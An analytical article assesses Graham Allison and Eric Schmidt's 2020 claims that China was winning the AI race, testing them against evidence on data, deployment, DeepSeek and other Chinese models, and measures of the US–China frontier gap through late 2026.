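# Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt's 2020 claim that China was winning the AI race

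## What exactly did Allison and Schmidt claim?

In August 2020 Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt warned Americans that China was overtaking the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Allison is a Harvard political scientist, a former assistant secretary of defense and a former director of the university's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. When the warning came out, he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. The two men made their case in more than one text, and the versions do not quite agree. In one they wrote that China had already pulled ahead "where it matters most", but in another, from the same month, they wrote that the United States still led and would keep leading for five years.

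A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The frontier gap is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese model, which analysts measure by the difference in test scores or the lag in months. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Deployment means using AI in products, firms and government, rather than inventing new methods. The remaining terms mainly concern events after 2020. Export controls are the US rules, greatly widened in October 2022, that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run or adapt it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

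Allison and Schmidt were writing more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and they meant something broader than frontier models by "AI". Their examples were the navigation app Waze, Amazon's product suggestions and programs that beat chess champions.

### The texts

Allison published the earliest version, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, in The National Interest in December 2019. The forecast's years are counted from that date, and the contents fit it, since Allison treated 2019 as the current year and quoted a speech of 5 November. The magazine's issue of 1 January 2020 carries what seems to be the print version, Allison's *The Clash of AI Superpowers* (2020). He signed the essay alone, but wrote that he had spent a year collaborating with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", and at the end he thanked a technology leader who had asked for anonymity. He also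 slipped by writing that "one of the authors" had visited SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, although the essay names only one author.

Eight months later both men signed the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which is nearly the same essay word for word, now with 58 footnotes. The visitor to SenseTime has become "Graham". It is hard to resist the inference that Schmidt was the anonymous collaborator all along, but it is an inference, and neither text confirms it. (Oddly, both versions quote "former Google CEO Eric Schmidt" as if he were an outside authority, including the one he signed.)

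The claim about "where it matters most" comes from *Is China Winning the AI Race?*, a much shorter column about the COVID-19 pandemic that Project Syndicate published the same month and The ASEAN Post reprinted in full. Readers can easily confuse the column with the paper because the Belfer Center's recommended citation for the paper also lists Project Syndicate as the publisher. Only the paper contains the five-year forecast.

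The last two publications date from December 2021. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) compared the United States and China in AI and five other technologies. According to the Belfer Center, it began as a set of memos for the new administration after the November 2020 election. Schmidt was one of six outside reviewers and is listed among the report's key sources on AI, but he is not one of its four authors. A Wall Street Journal article by Allison and Schmidt came out a day after the report, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

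### Three claims of different strength

The August 2020 paper sorts its evidence under six headings. Under product markets, Allison and Schmidt compared 900 million Chinese users of WeChat Pay with 22 million American users of Apple Pay. Under financial markets, they counted five Chinese companies among the world's top ten AI startups. Under research publications and patents, they noted that China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018. Under results in international competitions, they cited a 2018 face-recognition test in which Chinese teams took the top five places. Under talent, they compared 185,000 Chinese computer science graduates a year with 65,000 American ones. The last heading, national operating environments, covers laws, attitudes to privacy and how close companies are to the state.

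These are mostly measures of scale, such as users, patents, graduates and money. Allison and Schmidt wrote little about compute. They noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116, but according to the headline of the announcement they cited, the United States kept its advantage in performance. They did not mention GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released that summer.

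From this evidence they drew conclusions that are easy to run together and need separate tests.

Allison and Schmidt's most concrete claim was that China already led in particular applications. They wrote that in many cases it had become "the world's undisputed No. 1", naming payments, face recognition, speech technology, commercial drones and the equipment for 5G mobile networks. They thought the United States had more or less conceded the race in face recognition over privacy concerns.

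Allison and Schmidt also made the broader claim that the two countries were equals. They wrote that China "stands today as a full-spectrum peer competitor", meaning that it equalled the United States across commercial and national-security applications of AI. They were rebuking American officials who still called China a "near-peer competitor". The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a country can be a peer overall while ahead in payments and behind in chips. It is also hard to refute outright, because they set no threshold for what counts as a peer.

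Near the end of the paper, in a section of advice on how America could win, Allison and Schmidt gave their "best judgment" that "on the current trajectory" the United States would keep "a narrow lead over the next five years" and that China would "catch up and pass us quickly thereafter". The forecast is worded the same way in both versions of the paper. The five years end in December 2024 if counted from the first version and in August 2025 if counted from the second. When Allison and Schmidt revised the paper, they changed Henry Kissinger's age from ninety-six to ninety-seven and "three years ago" to "four years ago", but they left "the next five years" alone. They may have meant to restart the five-year period, or they may not have thought about it, so it is fair to check the forecast against both dates.

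Allison and Schmidt put no number on "quickly" and did not specify what the lead was in. At the start of the paper they warned of China "overtaking the United States in applying AI in the decade ahead", which would make this a forecast about deployment, with a deadline around 2030. But they also said China already led in several applications, so if the five-year forecast concerned applications alone, it is hard to see what the remaining American lead consisted of. It is more natural to read the forecast as covering AI as a whole, including research. The claims are then at least consistent, with China ahead in some uses, level across the range of them, and slightly behind in AI overall until about 2025.

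### The conditions attached

Allison and Schmidt's forecast applies only if the "current trajectory" continues. They hoped it would not, and wrote the paper as a warning, insisting that the United States "can and must win" the race. If America still led in 2026, a critic could say they were wrong, while a defender could say that the warning worked or that something else had changed China's trajectory. The defender would have to show what changed, but the paper is little help because Allison and Schmidt never specified which trends made up the trajectory or how much change would count as leaving it.

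They also made their claim conditional on the kind of progress the coming decade would bring. If it turned out to be "an era of implementation", they wrote, "the advantage lies with China". They thought that applying AI depended above all on having large amounts of good data, and that China was ahead both in collecting it and in supplying cheap labour to clean it. But if the biggest advances came "from breakthrough leaps, like the development of deep learning", the advantage would be American. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind most modern AI.) Half of the field's "superstars" worked for American companies, and the United States could recruit from the whole world while China drew mainly on its own population. In a footnote, they referred readers to Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's article "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance"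 for more on this advantage.

The paper therefore includes the case against its own forecast that China would pass the United States soon after 2025. That forecast is hard to derive from Allison and Schmidt's premises without assuming that implementation would matter more in that decade. They don't say how likely that was, and it would have been better to state the assumption.

Allison and Schmidt also made smaller concessions. They expected the United States to keep its lead for a decade in enterprise software, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. They granted that China remained behind in breakthrough papers and that patent counts deserved "a grain of salt". The concession on semiconductors now looks large, since chips supply the compute, but they did not see it that way because they held that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power".

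### How the column went further

Almost none of this caution appears in the column. The paper says China is "on a trajectory to overtake the United States in the decade ahead", but the column says it is "already surpassing US capabilities where it matters most". The paper's statement that Beijing was succeeding in its effort to master AI became "it is mastering AI" in the column. The column also omits the five-year American lead, the choice between implementation and breakthroughs, and the concession on semiconductors.

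Allison and Schmidt did not define "where it matters most", but their examples all come from the pandemic. They described the lockdown of 60 million people in Hubei province, algorithms that tracked residents' movements, and phone apps that assigned each person a health status. They presented the pandemic as an early trial of how well each country could "mobilise AI at scale" when its security was under threat. Their claim was about the state's deployment of AI, not about whether Chinese laboratories had better AI, though a reader who saw only the sentence containing that phrase could reasonably think otherwise. They did not try to separate the effects of the algorithms from those of the lockdown.

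Later in the column, in a passage on cooperation, Allison and Schmidt wrote of "competing vigorously to sustain the US lead in AI", which implies that the US was still ahead and so contradicts their opening. The two statements are consistent if the opening is about deployment and the later phrase is about the field as a whole, which is roughly the paper's position. But people who read only the column couldn't have known that. The summary under its headline was milder than the opening and credited America with "some important competitive advantages".

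### What changed in 2021

By December 2021, Allison and colleagues no longer gave a specific year. They wrote that China already led in some technologies and would overtake the United States in others "within the next decade". For AI, they relied on the final report of Schmidt's commission, which said that China could become the world leader "in the next decade if current trends do not change". This moved the forecast from 2024 or 2025 to about 2031, and their AI section does not explain the change.

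The authors kept the condition about breakthroughs, but the leaps that would favour America were now "in algorithms and hardware", where the paper had mentioned only deep learning. They also corrected the name of the Go champion who lost to computers in 2017 and 2018, which both earlier versions gave as Lee Sedol instead of Ke Jie.

Some of the evidence had also changed, though not all in the same direction. Seven of the ten most valuable AI startups were now American and three Chinese, whereas the paper had listed five of each. The number of Chinese companies among the twenty most valuable internet firms had fallen from nine to seven. But China's lead in mobile payments had grown, with the Chinese now spending $150 for every dollar Americans spent, up from $50. The authors repeated that Chinese startups took half of the venture capital invested in AI "in 2018", but the article they cited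 came out in February 2018 and was about the year before. GPT-3 is again absent from the pages on AI, though it appears in the Belfer Center report's chapter on green energy, on a list of the year's breakthrough technologies.

The verdict was still that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor", this time "in the words of Eric Schmidt". The footnote cites the August 2020 paper, but Allison had already published the same wording under his own name in 2019. Schmidt also reviewed the report, was a key source for it and chaired the commission it quotes. The agreement between Harvard, the commission and Schmidt is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

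In the Wall Street Journal article, which Slashdot's *China Will Soon Lead the US in Tech* excerpts at length, Allison and Schmidt wrote that China was "ahead of the U.S. in crucial areas" of AI. They cited the commission's warning that China might take the global lead by 2030. These claims are closer to the column than to the paper, though "crucial areas" is more modest than "where it matters most", and they specified face recognition, voice recognition and financial technology.

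### Claims that later evidence can check

| Claim, in the authors' words | Where and when | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| In speech technology, Chinese firms are "beating American firms in all languages" | The National Interest, December 2019; Belfer Center, August 2020 | Error rates of the best Chinese and American systems of the time on the same recordings, in English and in other languages. User numbers do not settle it. |
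| The total data in China is "already far greater than in the United States" | Same two texts | Estimates of data volume in each country and, separately, whether the country with more data built the better systems. |
| Among the most-cited 1% of AI papers, America "will fall to second" by 2025 | Same two texts, from an Allen Institute for AI projection | Each country's share of the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2025. |
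| China is "already surpassing US capabilities where it matters most" | The ASEAN Post, reprinting the column of August 2020 | Deployment of AI by government and firms in both countries in 2020, since the column's examples are of that kind. |
| China is a "full-spectrum peer competitor" | All the texts except the Wall Street Journal excerpt, 2019 to 2021 | Whether China came close to the American level in every major commercial and military use, with no large field where it was far behind. |
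| The United States will keep "a narrow lead over the next five years" | The National Interest, December 2019; Belfer Center, August 2020 | The frontier gap up to December 2024 and August 2025, in months and in test scores: did America lead, and was the lead narrow? |
| China will then "catch up and pass us quickly thereafter" | Same two texts | A Chinese model at the top of broad independent comparisons. Two years is a generous reading of "quickly", which gives December 2026 and August 2027. |
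| For the next decade the United States "will maintain its lead" in advanced semiconductors, among other fields | Same two texts | The performance and the output of the best AI chips from each country, up to the end of 2029 and August 2030. |

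## Was China ahead in data and applications, and is it now?

In 2020 China led in several of the AI uses that Allison and Schmidt listed, and it has a large lead today in some kinds of deployment. But most of their figures counted customers, which is a poor measure of how good the AI was. They attributed the lead to China's wealth of data, an explanation that has held up poorly.

### The data argument

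Allison and Schmidt believed that good data matter most in applying AI, so the country that can collect the most should lead. They called China "the Saudi Arabia of the twenty-first century's most valuable commodity" because it has 1.4 billion people and, in their view, a government and a public that put security before privacy. Its companies and ministries could therefore collect more data than their American counterparts.

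The idea was already circulating. Axios' *New paper* (2017) quoted a study that called China's advantage in data "insurmountable", and the footnote to the Saudi Arabia line in the Belfer Center paper cites *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. To support their premise about privacy, Allison and Schmidt cited a 2017 poll in which 38% of Chinese internet users were willing to share personal data and 8% were unwilling, compared with 25% and 23% of Americans. They presented this as evidence about uses of data that improve public health and safety, but the pollsters had asked about sharing data in return for "benefits or rewards". They gave no source for their statement that China's total data was already far greater than America's.

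Other researchers had already looked at that question and disagreed. In 2019, Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo split data into five dimensions, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* He judged the two countries level on quantity, China ahead on depth and access, and the United States ahead on quality and diversity, though this was more a framework than a measurement. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither country had a general advantage and that analysts could compare them only sector by sector. They also pointed out that the biggest American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, while the biggest Chinese ones earned nearly all of theirs at home. That weakens the argument that China's population gives it an advantage in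 data. Allison and Schmidt themselves put Facebook's users at 2.4 billion, a billion more than China's population.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a more basic objection in June 2020, in the article that Allison and Schmidt cited in a footnote. They argued that data rarely help with any problem other than the one they were collected for, so surveillance records would do little for drug discovery or self-driving cars. In January 2021, Peter Cowhey and Susan Shirk of the University of California San Diego criticised Allison by name in *The Danger of Exaggerating China's Technological Prowess*. They called the Saudi Arabia line a "fashionable metaphor" and an example of how outdated analogies lead to bad policy. Jason Matheny, a member of Schmidt's own commission, also said that data were not "a general-purpose resource", according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that he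 directed.

The metaphor fails because a barrel of oil will run any engine, while a dataset trains a system only for tasks that resemble it. A face-recognition system learns from photographs labelled by person which details distinguish one face from another. A lender can use millions of payment records, each listing a payer, shop, amount and time, to predict who will repay a loan, and Allison and Schmidt were right that WeChat Pay's records were valuable for that. But neither dataset contains the text a machine would need to learn to write, or the road scenes it would need to learn to drive.

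The systems that came to dominate AI after 2022 mainly needed text. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides the training of a language model into three stages: pretraining on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw material, fine-tuning on examples of how to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on tasks for the model to attempt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, reports that the leading American labs scrape the public internet, draw on their own search results and social media feeds, collect scientific publications, and buy labelled data from specialist suppliers. It does not list payment records or police photographs among their sources.

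Luong judges that the United States still leads in large, high-quality training sets, though China is closing the gap fast. Her figures don't settle the question, because she compares the 36 trillion tokens behind Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with the 9,000 trillion behind an Nvidia model trained on video, which she calls an outlier. Much of the public web is open to developers in both countries, and ARI counts "asymmetric internet access" among China's advantages. Allison and Schmidt did mention English, the resource that mattered most. They described it as the universal language of science, business and the web, but treated it as an American advantage in building platforms and didn't connect it with training data.

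Allison and Schmidt named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as Chinese "national champions". Luong's partial list of the top Chinese labs has DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Only Alibaba is on both lists, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist in 2020. If the older data on hundreds of millions of users' payments, faces and voices had been the decisive asset, it is hard to see how companies without it became leaders.

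Frey and Osborne expected AI's need for data to bring diminishing returns, perhaps even another "AI winter", and thought leadership would go to whoever learned to do more with less data. They were wrong about the next leap, which came from training models on far more data.

### Payments, faces, speech and drones

Mobile payments were Allison and Schmidt's most lopsided example. Even after allowing for China's larger population, WeChat Pay had about ten users in China for every Apple Pay user in the United States. But the figure measures the size of a market, and a phone wallet can succeed with very little AI. Americans also already had credit cards, as Allison and Schmidt noted. China's lead in payments was real and had grown by 2021, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, treats mobile payments as one of a few domains in which China deployed digital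 technology at scale while most of its businesses were slow to digitise.

Face recognition is the one case where the paper offered a proper test of ability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, ran the 2018 competition. The Shanghai company Yitu took the first two places, SenseTime the next two, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute the fifth. A competition ranks only those who enter it, but this is good evidence that Chinese systems were among the best. It is also the case that suits the data argument best, because the Party had given four companies access to a database of over 1.4 billion citizens' photographs, which were the right kind of data for the task. (The claim that Chinese firms had a million times more images than American ones rests on one unnamed venture capitalist.)

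How much each country *used* face recognition was a policy choice, and San Francisco had banned it. Allison and Schmidt also cited the market share of Chinese camera makers, but that measures hardware sales, and the article they footnoted already reported that American sanctions had made that dominance less clear. SenseTime, which they called the world's most valuable AI startup, has since moved into other businesses, and Luong counts it among China's major cloud providers.

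Allison and Schmidt's claim that Chinese firms were beating American ones at speech recognition "in all languages" had the weakest support. They compared iFlytek's 700 million users with the 375 million people who spoke to Apple's Siri, but the iFlytek figure comes from the company's own press release, and its "user base" may not count the same thing. Neither figure measures accuracy. For that, they relied on a blog post in which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that iFlytek regularly beat Google and Microsoft in competitions held in English. They also cited a Stanford contest in which Chinese teams took three of the top five places, but it tested reading comprehension, not speech recognition. Chinese firms may well have been the best at recognising Chinese, and perhaps English too, but nothing in the paper supports the claim about all languages. Speech has since become one function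 of general-purpose models, and Alibaba says its Qwen family handles 119 languages.

DJI's 70% share of the world drone market is a manufacturing success. Allison and Schmidt fairly called the AI in a commercial drone "elementary", so market share is a poor guide to who was ahead in AI. American policy has also heavily restricted where DJI can sell. The US Army had stopped buying its drones before the paper came out, the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in December 2020, and in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission closed the American market to new foreign-made models unless it grants an exemption.

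### The pandemic as evidence

In their ASEAN Post column, Allison and Schmidt based their stronger claim on the response to the coronavirus. They wrote that, thanks to China's large datasets, Beijing had "succeeded where the government in Washington, DC, failed".

The best-known tool was the health code. Richard Uber, a US Air Force officer, described how it worked in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*. China requires an identity document to activate a SIM card, so a phone's location history can be linked to a named person. The app compared that history with official reports of confirmed cases and gave each user a coloured QR code. Green meant no known risk, yellow meant a week at home and red meant two weeks of quarantine. People had to show the code to board transport or check into a hotel. Ant Financial, the company behind Alipay, began the first test in Zhejiang province on 11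 February 2020 and received 100 million queries that day. Within a week the government decided to extend it nationwide.

This is mostly database work. The difficulty, as Uber explains, was combining records from different sources and probably in different formats. A rule that flags anyone who shared a location with a confirmed case needs no machine learning, though the operators may have used some. Uber also sorted the technologies behind 761 Chinese "AI solutions" to the pandemic, and counted cloud services and data management 400 times and machine learning and problem solving 248 times. Some tools did depend on AI, such as hospital software that read lung scans and an iFlytek voice system that could phone up to 800,000 people a day to ask about their symptoms.

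The dates are a bigger problem for the column. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. By 17 February, according to an official Chinese timeline that Uber reproduces, new cases outside Hubei had fallen for 13 days in a row. The fall therefore began about a week before the first health code went into use. The codes may have helped later, when people went back to work, but they can't have caused the initial fall. Taiwan, with 23.8 million people, had recorded only 741 cases and 7 deaths by mid-December 2020, and Uber points to its early checks on travellers from Wuhan. Taiwan's doctors were acting on a warning from Li Wenliang, a Wuhan physician whom the Chinese authorities forced to retract it.

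Containment was therefore poor evidence of strength in AI. It was better evidence for another point in the column, that the state could mobilise an industry quickly. Uber called the technology sector's response "astounding" and thought China would organise itself in much the same way in a war.

### First in adoption, second overall

Other analysts at the time shared part of Allison and Schmidt's view. Uber reviewed several comparisons of national AI industries, all of which ranked the United States first and China second. The most detailed, by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2019, gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. China came first in two of the six categories, data and adoption, and the United States came last of the three in adoption. BCG consultants Candelon, Gombeaud and Khodabandeh (2021) also found China ahead in adoption.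 Using a 2020 survey, they reported in *China's response to COVID showed the world how to make the most of AI* that 76% of Chinese companies outside the technology sector had adopted AI, against 40% in the United States, though they still regarded the United States as the leader in innovation.

Ding disagrees about adoption. He criticises Allison and Schmidt's paper by name for judging China by its startups, internet giants and research spending, rather than by how widely ordinary businesses take up AI, which he thinks matters most for a general-purpose technology. This is a little unfair, since Allison and Schmidt set out to warn about "applying AI". In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, and a 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized enterprises had begun projects to run their business on data-based predictions.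 Both sets of findings can be true, because the Center for Data Innovation counted employees at firms that were using or merely piloting AI, which gives large companies most of the weight, while Ding's figures reflect the many small ones. China's lead in adoption around 2020 was probably real among big companies and in consumer apps, but doubtful across the economy as a whole.

### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

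Most of the recent evidence on AI use by Chinese firms and the public shows what the government intends rather than how much AI they use. China's State Council set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services in August 2025, and Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many sectors and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Revenue is also a weak guide to use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China, but Luong notes that Chinese consumers dislike paying for software and that Beijing subsidises access, so people may be using a great deal of AI that earns very little.

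Driverless taxis allow a closer comparison. According to the study that Axios quoted in 2017, Chinese self-driving technology was two years behind America's, but Chinese companies were expected to become at least joint leaders. Baidu started running driverless taxis in Beijing in October 2020, at first without charging fares. In autumn 2025 it reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, which Waymo, Google's sister company, had reached about six months earlier.

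China's lead is clearest in factories. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of them, according to the International Federation of Robotics' annual count as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation itself reports that American factories installed about 38,000. It also calculates that the United States has 307 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and China has 166, so China's total partly reflects the size of its workforce. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed program and use little or no AI.

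Luong thinks the factories could revive the data argument in a better form. As Chinese firms put cheap open-weight models into robots and production lines, they collect records of physical work that American labs would struggle to obtain. This version avoids Frey and Osborne's objection because data from robots are the kind needed to train them. It is still a forecast, and Luong says only that the advantage "may compound".

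The biggest change since 2020 is the spread of Chinese models abroad, which Allison and Schmidt did not foresee. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, making Qwen the largest model family there. This count shows which models developers like to build on, but it doesn't measure how many people use the adaptations.

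OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, publishes how many tokens each model processes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026 with 41 trillion, according to Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. An updated version soon overtook it and processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, when the original came second, according to Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. That week, the six Chinese models in the top nine alone handled more than half of the platform's tokens, 111 trillion out of 210 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

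These numbers cover one marketplace. Liu points out that they exclude purchases made directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. The first two exclusions leave out most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, and the third leaves out much of the use of open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, which developers can afford to run in bulk. Anthropic's Claude models ranked first by spending in most categories of task. In coding, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending, and the updated V4.1 Flash ranked sixth with 5.2%.

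In 2020, Allison and Schmidt expected China's strength to come from its enormous home market and America's from platforms that the rest of the world would have to use. For language models, the pattern has partly reversed, with the Asia Society report describing foreign demand as the "growth engine" for Chinese labs.

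## Did China overtake the United States in the most capable models?

No Chinese model had taken the overall lead by early December 2026. American companies had the best models on both dates when Allison and Schmidt's five-year period could be said to end. Their lead has varied from more than a year in early 2024 to a few months, or a few weeks on some measures, in July 2026.

### The gap after ChatGPT

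When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies had nothing comparable to offer the public. Baidu, one of Allison and Schmidt's "national champions", presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone that August. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts at the time thought the United States was three years or more ahead. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap before DeepSeek at two to three years.

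Those were impressions, but the research group Epoch AI has measured China's lag using an index that combines many test results into one score. To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and looks up when the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Between 2023 and late 2025, the lag averaged seven months and was never less than four.

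### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token to a few specialised parts of itself. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it takes little computation to train and run for its size. Others had built such models before, but DeepSeek's engineers found a better way to spread the work among the experts. They also compressed the data that the model stores about earlier text, trained it to predict more than one token ahead, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory than the usual 16-bit ones.

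In its technical report, DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and trial runs, and the figure also omits salaries and the price of buying the chips. Comparing it with what American companies spent on whole data centres was therefore misleading. V3 was still efficient. Epoch estimates that it took about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, and an updated version from March 2025 scored almost 11 points higher than the first GPT-4.

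R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1 had shown in September 2024 that such training worked, but OpenAI kept the details secret. In the method DeepSeek published, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training then makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without worked examples. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on a small set of readable examples. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, which again excludes the cost of V3 itself.

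Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The fall showed how surprised investors were, but R1 had not overtaken the best American model. The table uses Epoch's index to compare each DeepSeek model with the highest-scoring American model available at its release.

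| Date | DeepSeek model | Score | Best American model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | V3, updated | 136.5 | o1 | 142.7 |
| May 2025 | R1, updated | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | 138.5 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, and the margins of error for R1 and o1 overlap slightly. Still, DeepSeek was further behind at the end of 2025 than at the beginning. V3.1 had both a fast mode and a reasoning mode, and its low score may come from the fast mode. V3.2 reduced the computation needed to process long texts by using only selected parts of the earlier text for each new token.

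The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

### Who led when the five years ended

OpenAI's o1 led in December 2024, the first of the two end dates. DeepSeek's V3 scored six points lower, even after its March 2025 update. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so six points is about five months of progress.

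By the second date, August 2025, GPT-5 led with a score of 150.0. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 145.3. The American model o3 had passed that score in April, so China lagged by about four months.

Allison and Schmidt were therefore right that the United States would still be ahead after five years, and "narrow" fairly describes its lead on both dates. The word is less accurate for 2023 and early 2024, when the lead was more than a year. Their more important prediction, that China would then quickly pass the United States, has to be judged by what happened next.

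### The Chinese models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model does multi-step programming work with little help, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6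 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a broad mix of tests, placed K3 third in the world, behind those two models.

K3 was the closest a Chinese developer had come to overtaking the United States. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarised a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Moonshot's own results were more mixed than that title suggests. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count of those results by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

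By mid-September, K3 had dropped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models that ranked above it. In late November, Gul still described the frontier as mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If "quickly" means within two years, China missed the first deadline, December 2026, and has until August 2027 to meet the second.

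### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, estimated it at about 15% early in the year. Its estimate fell to 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to ChinaTechNews and China Daily.

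Part of the trouble is that a percentage gap doesn't mean much on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The 2025 edition of the AI Index measured the gap on Arena, where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% comes from the same scale, where the best models score around 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. CAISI uses a similar scale with a different starting point, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 37%. The odds are more informative, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's.

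The choice of tasks matters even more. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests, where both scored close to full marks. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 32%. Easy tests hide differences, and developers can train towards public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in their data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. That is a good reason to trust CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap over DeepSeek's estimate of two months, although CAISI is part of the US government and the United States is one of the competitors.

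Estimates of the gap in months also vary. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. A Mozilla report also estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

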